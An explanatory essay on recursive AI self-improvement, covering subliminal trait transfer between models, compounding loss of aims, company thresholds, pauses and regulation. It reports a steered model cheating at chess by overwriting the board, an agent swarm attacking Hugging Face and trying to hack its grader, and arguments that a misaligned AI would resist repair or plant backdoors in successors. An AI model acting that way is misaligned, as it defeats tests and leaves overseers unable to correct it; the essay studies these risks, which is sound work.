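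In the last experiment, the teacher played chess against a program it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. A steering vector made the teacher try to cheat in every game. Students trained on number sequences from the steered teacher tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent of games when the numbers came from an unsteered teacher or from teachers steered at random.

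*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that student models pick up the teacher's trait along with related ones, in clear clusters. Early in training, similar traits rise together, and the differences between them appear later. A lab that measured only the trait it was worried about could therefore miss others.

### How far these experiments apply to real successors

The danger is limited because it requires a shared base model. It can arise when an earlier release writes training data for a later one built on the same pretrained model, but not when the successor is pretrained from new random weights. The old model can still influence such a successor through the visible content of its data, but people can at least look for that. A lab could also use a model from a different family to write or rewrite sensitive training data.

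The effect also depends heavily on what the student is trained on. In the chess experiment, students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible next words, which carry far more information than the text alone. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on a completely new skill, predicting the output of a small random network, students partly learned it from these probabilities but learned only the format of the answers from plain text. A lab that trains on its own model's output can use the probabilities, so the weaker transfer through plain text isn't much protection.

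*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, full training might transfer much less. The students in *Beyond Owls* all used LoRA, so those experiments can't show whether it does. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

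Hidden traits may also fade over successive generations. The chess students picked up about 53 per cent of the difference between the original model and the teacher. If each later student picked up the same share from the one before, only about 4 per cent of the difference would remain after five rounds. But if training also rewarded cheating, it could strengthen the tendency to cheat again in each generation.

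The experiments show that filtering out suspicious content doesn't guarantee clean training data. Dubiński and colleagues studied simpler traits because complex misalignment is hard to produce and measure reliably, so the results don't show that a long-term aim, such as a plan to avoid shutdown, would pass from one generation to the next.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that each successor has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the intended aims, that the steps are independent, and that nobody repairs any failures. The chance that the aims survive 20 steps is then 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. If the chance at each step is 95 per cent, the chance over 20 steps falls to about 36 per cent, even though most people would be pleased with a 95 per cent success rate for a single model.

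The chance that the aims survive depends heavily on whether failures at each step are independent. Suppose two training methods look equally good, but one always preserves the aims and the other loses them 10 per cent of the time. A lab that picks one at random and keeps using it has an average failure rate of 5 per cent at the first step, as before. But the aims now have a 56 per cent chance of surviving 20 generations, because the good method never fails. The lab would do even better if it could find out early which method it had.

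Aims can also shift gradually. If each generation moves them by one unit in a random direction, 20 generations move them by about 4.5 units, because many of the shifts cancel out. If every shift is in the same direction, they move by 20 units. Shifts in the same direction are more likely when training rewards every generation for the same fault, such as only appearing to finish a task.

### What correction changes

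People can find some altered aims by testing a successor before it starts work. Suppose that each successor has a 5 per cent chance of losing the aims of the system that built it, and that people have some chance of noticing and repairing the fault before the next successor is built.

| Share of losses that people catch and repair | Chance that the aims survive 20 steps |
|---|---|
| none | 36% |
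| 90 per cent at every step | 90% |
| 95 per cent at first, falling by five points a step | 59% |

In the last row, each successor is harder to check than the one before, until people catch nothing at the 20th step. Good early checks still help, but much of the risk comes in the later steps.

Even the 90 per cent check only slows the decline. The chance that the aims survive 100 steps would be about 61 per cent, because a fault that gets past the check is never removed. The outlook is better if people can also repair inherited faults. Suppose each step still has a 5 per cent chance of losing the aims, but lost aims have a 50 per cent chance of being restored at the next step. The chance that the current system has the intended aims then settles at about 91 per cent, however many generations pass.

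A lab can make such repairs if it has a reference that doesn't come from the latest model, such as a written description of the intended behaviour, training data that people have checked, or older models it trusts. If it trains each successor from these, an error in one generation doesn't automatically enter the next. This becomes harder as AI produces more of the data and writes more of the description.

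Omohundro's argument about goal preservation implies that a system that has lost the intended aims will protect its new ones and resist repair. The 50 per cent chance in the example could then fall to almost nothing. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupt all the later ones. Such an AI could choose the training data, write the tests or add a backdoor, so it wouldn't need to depend on accidental transfer through number sequences.

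Some researchers hope to have AI do alignment research, so that corrections keep up with how fast AI systems change. Conitzer thinks getting help from capable AI is a good idea but sees a problem with handing over the whole job, because people would then do no alignment work after building the first automated alignment researcher. If that system were wrong about what people want, it would judge every later generation by the wrong standard, and its corrections would move successors away from the intended aims.

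## Rules for slowing, stopping or approving the next generation

People can't yet rely on an AI system's successor to keep the intended aims, or on tests to find every fault, so they need rules for when the next generation may go ahead. Ord lists several that a law, an industry standard or a company policy could impose, including close monitoring, monthly limits on capability gains, pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. The main options act on different parts of the process and have different weaknesses.

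| Measure | What it acts on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | a company's duties once AI reaches a certain level | the company may notice late or dispute the result |
| Gate before training | the start of a large training run | research continues with existing models |
| Gate before internal use | a new model's first work inside the company | partly trained versions may already be at work |
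| Waiting period | the time between training a model and using it for research | the previous model carries on the research |
| Limit on monthly gain | the pace of progress | nobody agrees on how to measure capability |
| Compute limit | the chips available for research or training | better algorithms get more out of the same chips |
| Pause | all work on more capable models | rivals may continue in secret |
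| Report of generation time | what outsiders know | it slows nothing by itself |

A limit on monthly capability gains seems like a direct way to control a takeoff. Anthropic's scores on its own capability index have lately risen by about 29 points a year, or 2.4 a month, up from about 1.3 a month before, so a limit of 1.3 points a month would return the company to its old pace. Because new models arrive in jumps, the rule would need to limit the size of each jump as well. Otherwise, a lab that released nothing for a year could claim the right to a jump of more than 15 points. The rule would also give companies a reason to choose tests on which their models do badly.

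Compute is easier to measure than capability, and Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project favour limiting how much of it companies use for AI R&D. If algorithms kept getting three times as efficient each year, a fixed limit would allow nine times as much effective compute after two years, so regulators would have to keep tightening it. However, the limit would also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute for experiments. It would work best if a shortage of compute for experiments is what holds back progress, but a software-only explosion is also least likely in that case.

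Reports of how long each generation takes would help regulators set the other rules. A 60-day wait adds about a sixth to the time for a generation that takes a year, but doubles the time for one that takes two months.

### Thresholds at three companies

The leading AI companies have published policies that define levels of AI R&D ability and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months.

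At the High level, OpenAI has to meet a stricter security standard. At Critical, it has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. That is a strong commitment, but the test based on speed comes late. If progress is five times as fast as in 2024, 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace will have happened by the time there are three months of evidence.

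The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. AI reaches the lower one when its use has sped up AI progress substantially compared with the historical rate. It reaches the higher one when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The framework recommends protection against theft of the model's weights at both levels, with stronger protection at the higher one. Google DeepMind also promised to review the safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before using such models internally on a large scale. The word "substantially" leaves the company a lot of discretion. In October 2026 it said its progress hadn't sped up significantly, so it presumably doesn't think it has reached even the lower level.

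Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a more precise threshold, which the company calls dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, AI meets it when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating AI R&D, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

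### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In the first week of November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The statement was in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, so the company had reason to word it carefully.

On 6 November, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. She relied on METR's assessment, published the day before, that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. She hadn't seen the evidence that Anthropic removed.

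METR's estimate is too uncertain to show by itself whether progress has doubled, since METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR also compared current progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate of the earlier period. If Anthropic's models improved unusually fast for part of that time, progress now has to be faster to count as double under the policy than under METR's comparison.

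The rest of the wording makes the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic only has to expect a doubling rather than observe one, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. The critics who attribute the steeper line to a change in training methods haven't shown that AI's role is implausible, so they haven't shown that the second condition is unmet. Their explanation is still a good argument against forecasts of an imminent explosion.

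In its review of the August risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, even though the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Both conclusions can hold because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risks become high.

But the public heard about it late. Anthropic's public August report put the speed-up below 2, and according to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Mowshowitz notes that in late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more. METR's review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covers. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic's models would have gained more than seven months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time.

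Anthropic wrote this threshold, measures its own progress against it and can change it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since the previous report. There may be good reasons for a revision, since early thresholds were often vague. But the dispute shows how much discretion a company has even when the threshold contains a number. Anthropic could reduce that discretion if, before the next measurement, it named the index, the baseline period and the models that count, and if it let an outside body announce the result. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let legislators see the missing evidence.

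### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic has done

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

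Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, much as some banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. These agreements may need government support, because competitors that agree to hold back can break competition law. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stresses that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders confirm they have done so, without halting training or technical progress.

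The second part, published on 30 November, outlines a possible US law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days would limit self-improvement. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

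Lifland supports most of this. He expects disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is still poor, but prefers that to letting companies decide. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both points, but thinks even the best practice Anthropic holds up for others to copy is "woefully inadequate".

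Anthropic has taken some steps voluntarily. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects such as alignment. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic's 14-day wait, which it calls an experiment, applies only to research on improving the capabilities of future models.

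Some people doubt that Anthropic should have this role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition for customers and investors leads to bad outcomes, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares. A limit on the pace of development that applies to every company tends to favor whichever one is ahead. That is a reason for someone else to set the limit, though it doesn't show that the limit is wrong.

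### How six weeks can shrink to three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but far below six weeks, because Anthropic delayed a training run but not its research.

During the delay, researchers keep using their existing models to look for better algorithms. If efficiency triples each year, six weeks of work makes training about 13 per cent more efficient. The run that starts in January can use those improvements, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. Researchers can also use the chips reserved for the run for experiments until it starts.

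The lab loses the new model's help with research for six weeks. Suppose the new model would make research 6 per cent faster than the old one. Six weeks without it would then delay research by 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days. This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows how a long delay to one stage can have a small effect on the whole process. If Anthropic had stopped all its capabilities research for six weeks, the delay would have been much closer to six weeks.

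The estimate also depends on which model is dangerous. If the danger first appears several generations from now, the lab has plenty of time to make up the delay. If the delayed model is the dangerous one, most of the six weeks would count.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a company can lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late even if the delay hardly affects when dangerous AI arrives. The delay may also have benefits beyond the added time, for example if the extra staff fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the weights.

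A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. The AI Futures Project estimates how much two such periods would delay AI that fully automates AI R&D and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
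| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. The second row is based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock, who got similar delays from the same group's model, conclude that Amodei's present proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he had hoped for.

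Häggström objects more strongly. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to about 85. He especially criticizes Anthropic for making the longer wait conditional on its competitors doing the same. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever others do. People who share this view want the labs to stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA). Whether a company should stop alone depends partly on how its rivals would respond.

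### A game between two developers

Conitzer models this as a game. Two parties, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts it gains 1, and the other party gains nothing from that. Each process also causes expected damage r to both parties, wherever it runs. If the risks add up, the payoff to a party is:

- 1 − 2r if both start;
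- 1 − r if only it starts;
- −r if only the other party starts;
- 0 if neither does.

Starting changes a party's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other party does, so a party does better by starting if r is below 1. But the two parties are better off both starting than both holding back only if 1 − 2r is above 0, that is, if r is below ½. The table gives one party's payoffs for the values of r that Conitzer uses, and for a case where the risks are not additive.

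| Risk | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = ¼, risks add | ½ | ¾ | −¼ | 0 | both start, and both gain |
| r = ¾, risks add | −½ | ¼ | −¾ | 0 | both start, and both lose |
| r = 3/2, risks add | −2 | −½ | −3/2 | 0 | neither starts |
| r = 3/2, one shared risk | −½ | −½ | −3/2 | 0 | both start, or neither does |

With r at ¾, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by starting, regardless of what the other does, yet both would prefer that neither started. People often describe the AI race this way. But at a much higher risk, with r at 3/2, the dilemma disappears because a party that starts hurts itself more than it gains, even if its rival has already started.

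The last row assumes that self-improving AI is either disastrous whoever builds it or safe whoever builds it, so a second project adds no risk. Starting is a bad idea if the other party holds back. Once the other party has started, though, holding back leaves the risk unchanged and gives up the benefit, so a party might as well start too. Conitzer compares this with two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if living there alone, but if one does so anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He suspects people could end up in the bad outcome through habit, because they have always lit small candles and the shop now sells only big ones.

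He thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose a second project adds some fraction of the first one's risk. When r is 3/2, joining a rival who has already started is worthwhile only if that fraction is below two thirds. The argument that "they will do it anyway" therefore depends on how much danger one more project adds, and people who use it rarely give a figure.

The two kinds of game need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by breaking an agreement even if it is sure the other will keep it, so an agreement needs penalties. In the shared-risk game, a party that can see its rival has stopped has no reason to continue, so good verification might be enough, but only if both parties think the risk is high. If one believes the risk r is ¼, it will start whatever its rival does, and because the risk is shared, the more worried rival will then do better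 by joining in.

Conitzer treats the single, one-time button press as a simplification, since real developers can speed up or slow down, watch each other and respond. He notes that people could make the choice more clear-cut by agreeing on a red line. He worries more that nobody understands the risks well enough to put a value on r.

### What a joint pause would need

According to *When AI Builds Itself*, a meaningful slowdown or pause would require several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if such a system existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

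Training runs are hard to verify because they are much easier to hide than missile silos, and because chips and electricity have many other uses. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but it looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would probably need access to the chips or to records of what ran on them. A pause on research would be even harder to verify, because many experiments need only a small part of a data centre.

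As algorithms improve, training runs become easier to hide. If efficiency triples each year, a run that needs 90,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in two years. Whoever continued in secret could take the lead, so the temptation to cheat is large.

Anthropic points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement about a complicated technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987, destroyed a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But the equipment and trust behind such agreements took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think the world has that long to build them for AI.

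One company could pause immediately on its own, but Anthropic argues that this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause, because it would mostly change who is in front. Scientific American reported that the company gave few specifics about a global mechanism, and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doesn't think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown. The later training delay is some evidence against his view, though it is a small step compared with a pause.

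Governments have made a modest start. Amodei welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by employees, calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools. One signatory warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

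### What the law requires for internal use

A company could build several generations of AI without releasing any of them, so it matters whether the law covers systems that only the company's staff use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) partly covers them. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

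These developers also have to send the state a summary of their assessments of such risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This gives company thresholds some legal force, but a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, and the fine is small for a company with billions in revenue.

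The European Union's AI Act deals mainly with models that a company puts on the European market. Its preamble says the duties for general-purpose models shouldn't apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only did AI research inside a lab might be exempt, at least until the company sold it or built it into a product.

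Neither law makes a company get approval before it lets a new model work on the next one. The quarterly summaries would also become less useful in a takeoff, because a company that builds a new generation every two months could finish one between reports. Amodei's proposal would fill much of this gap by requiring a risk assessment before each training run and each internal use, and by letting the government block either. Anthropic already has a rule requiring a review before internal deployment, according to its August report, but the company decides for itself whether a model passes.

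### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI development would delay the benefits its developers expect. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay. He thinks stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

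Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind the best American ones, so a long pause by US companies alone could use up their lead. Amodei also believes that a leading company can get others to adopt better safety practices, because job candidates and customers ask for them, and that it has less influence if it falls behind.

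Slowing down could also be unnecessary. If the feedback from one generation to the next is too weak to sustain acceleration, progress will slow by itself, and strict limits would hold back useful systems for little gain. This is a stronger argument against a permanent limit than a temporary one, which people could lift once evidence showed that the feedback was weak.

Lifland, by contrast, thinks the rivalry with China probably makes an international agreement necessary, because the slowdown he considers necessary would last many years, far longer than the US lead. He argues that the United States should pause AI R&D as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan gives up some of the lead for a chance of an agreement.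 Whether that is wise depends on how China would respond, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

Competition is a much weaker argument against short waits. A lab that keeps using its old model during a 90-day wait loses at most a month and a half, unless the new model does research more than twice as fast. That is small compared with a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers, though it could matter between American companies only a few months apart. A law that bound all the American companies would remove most of that problem.
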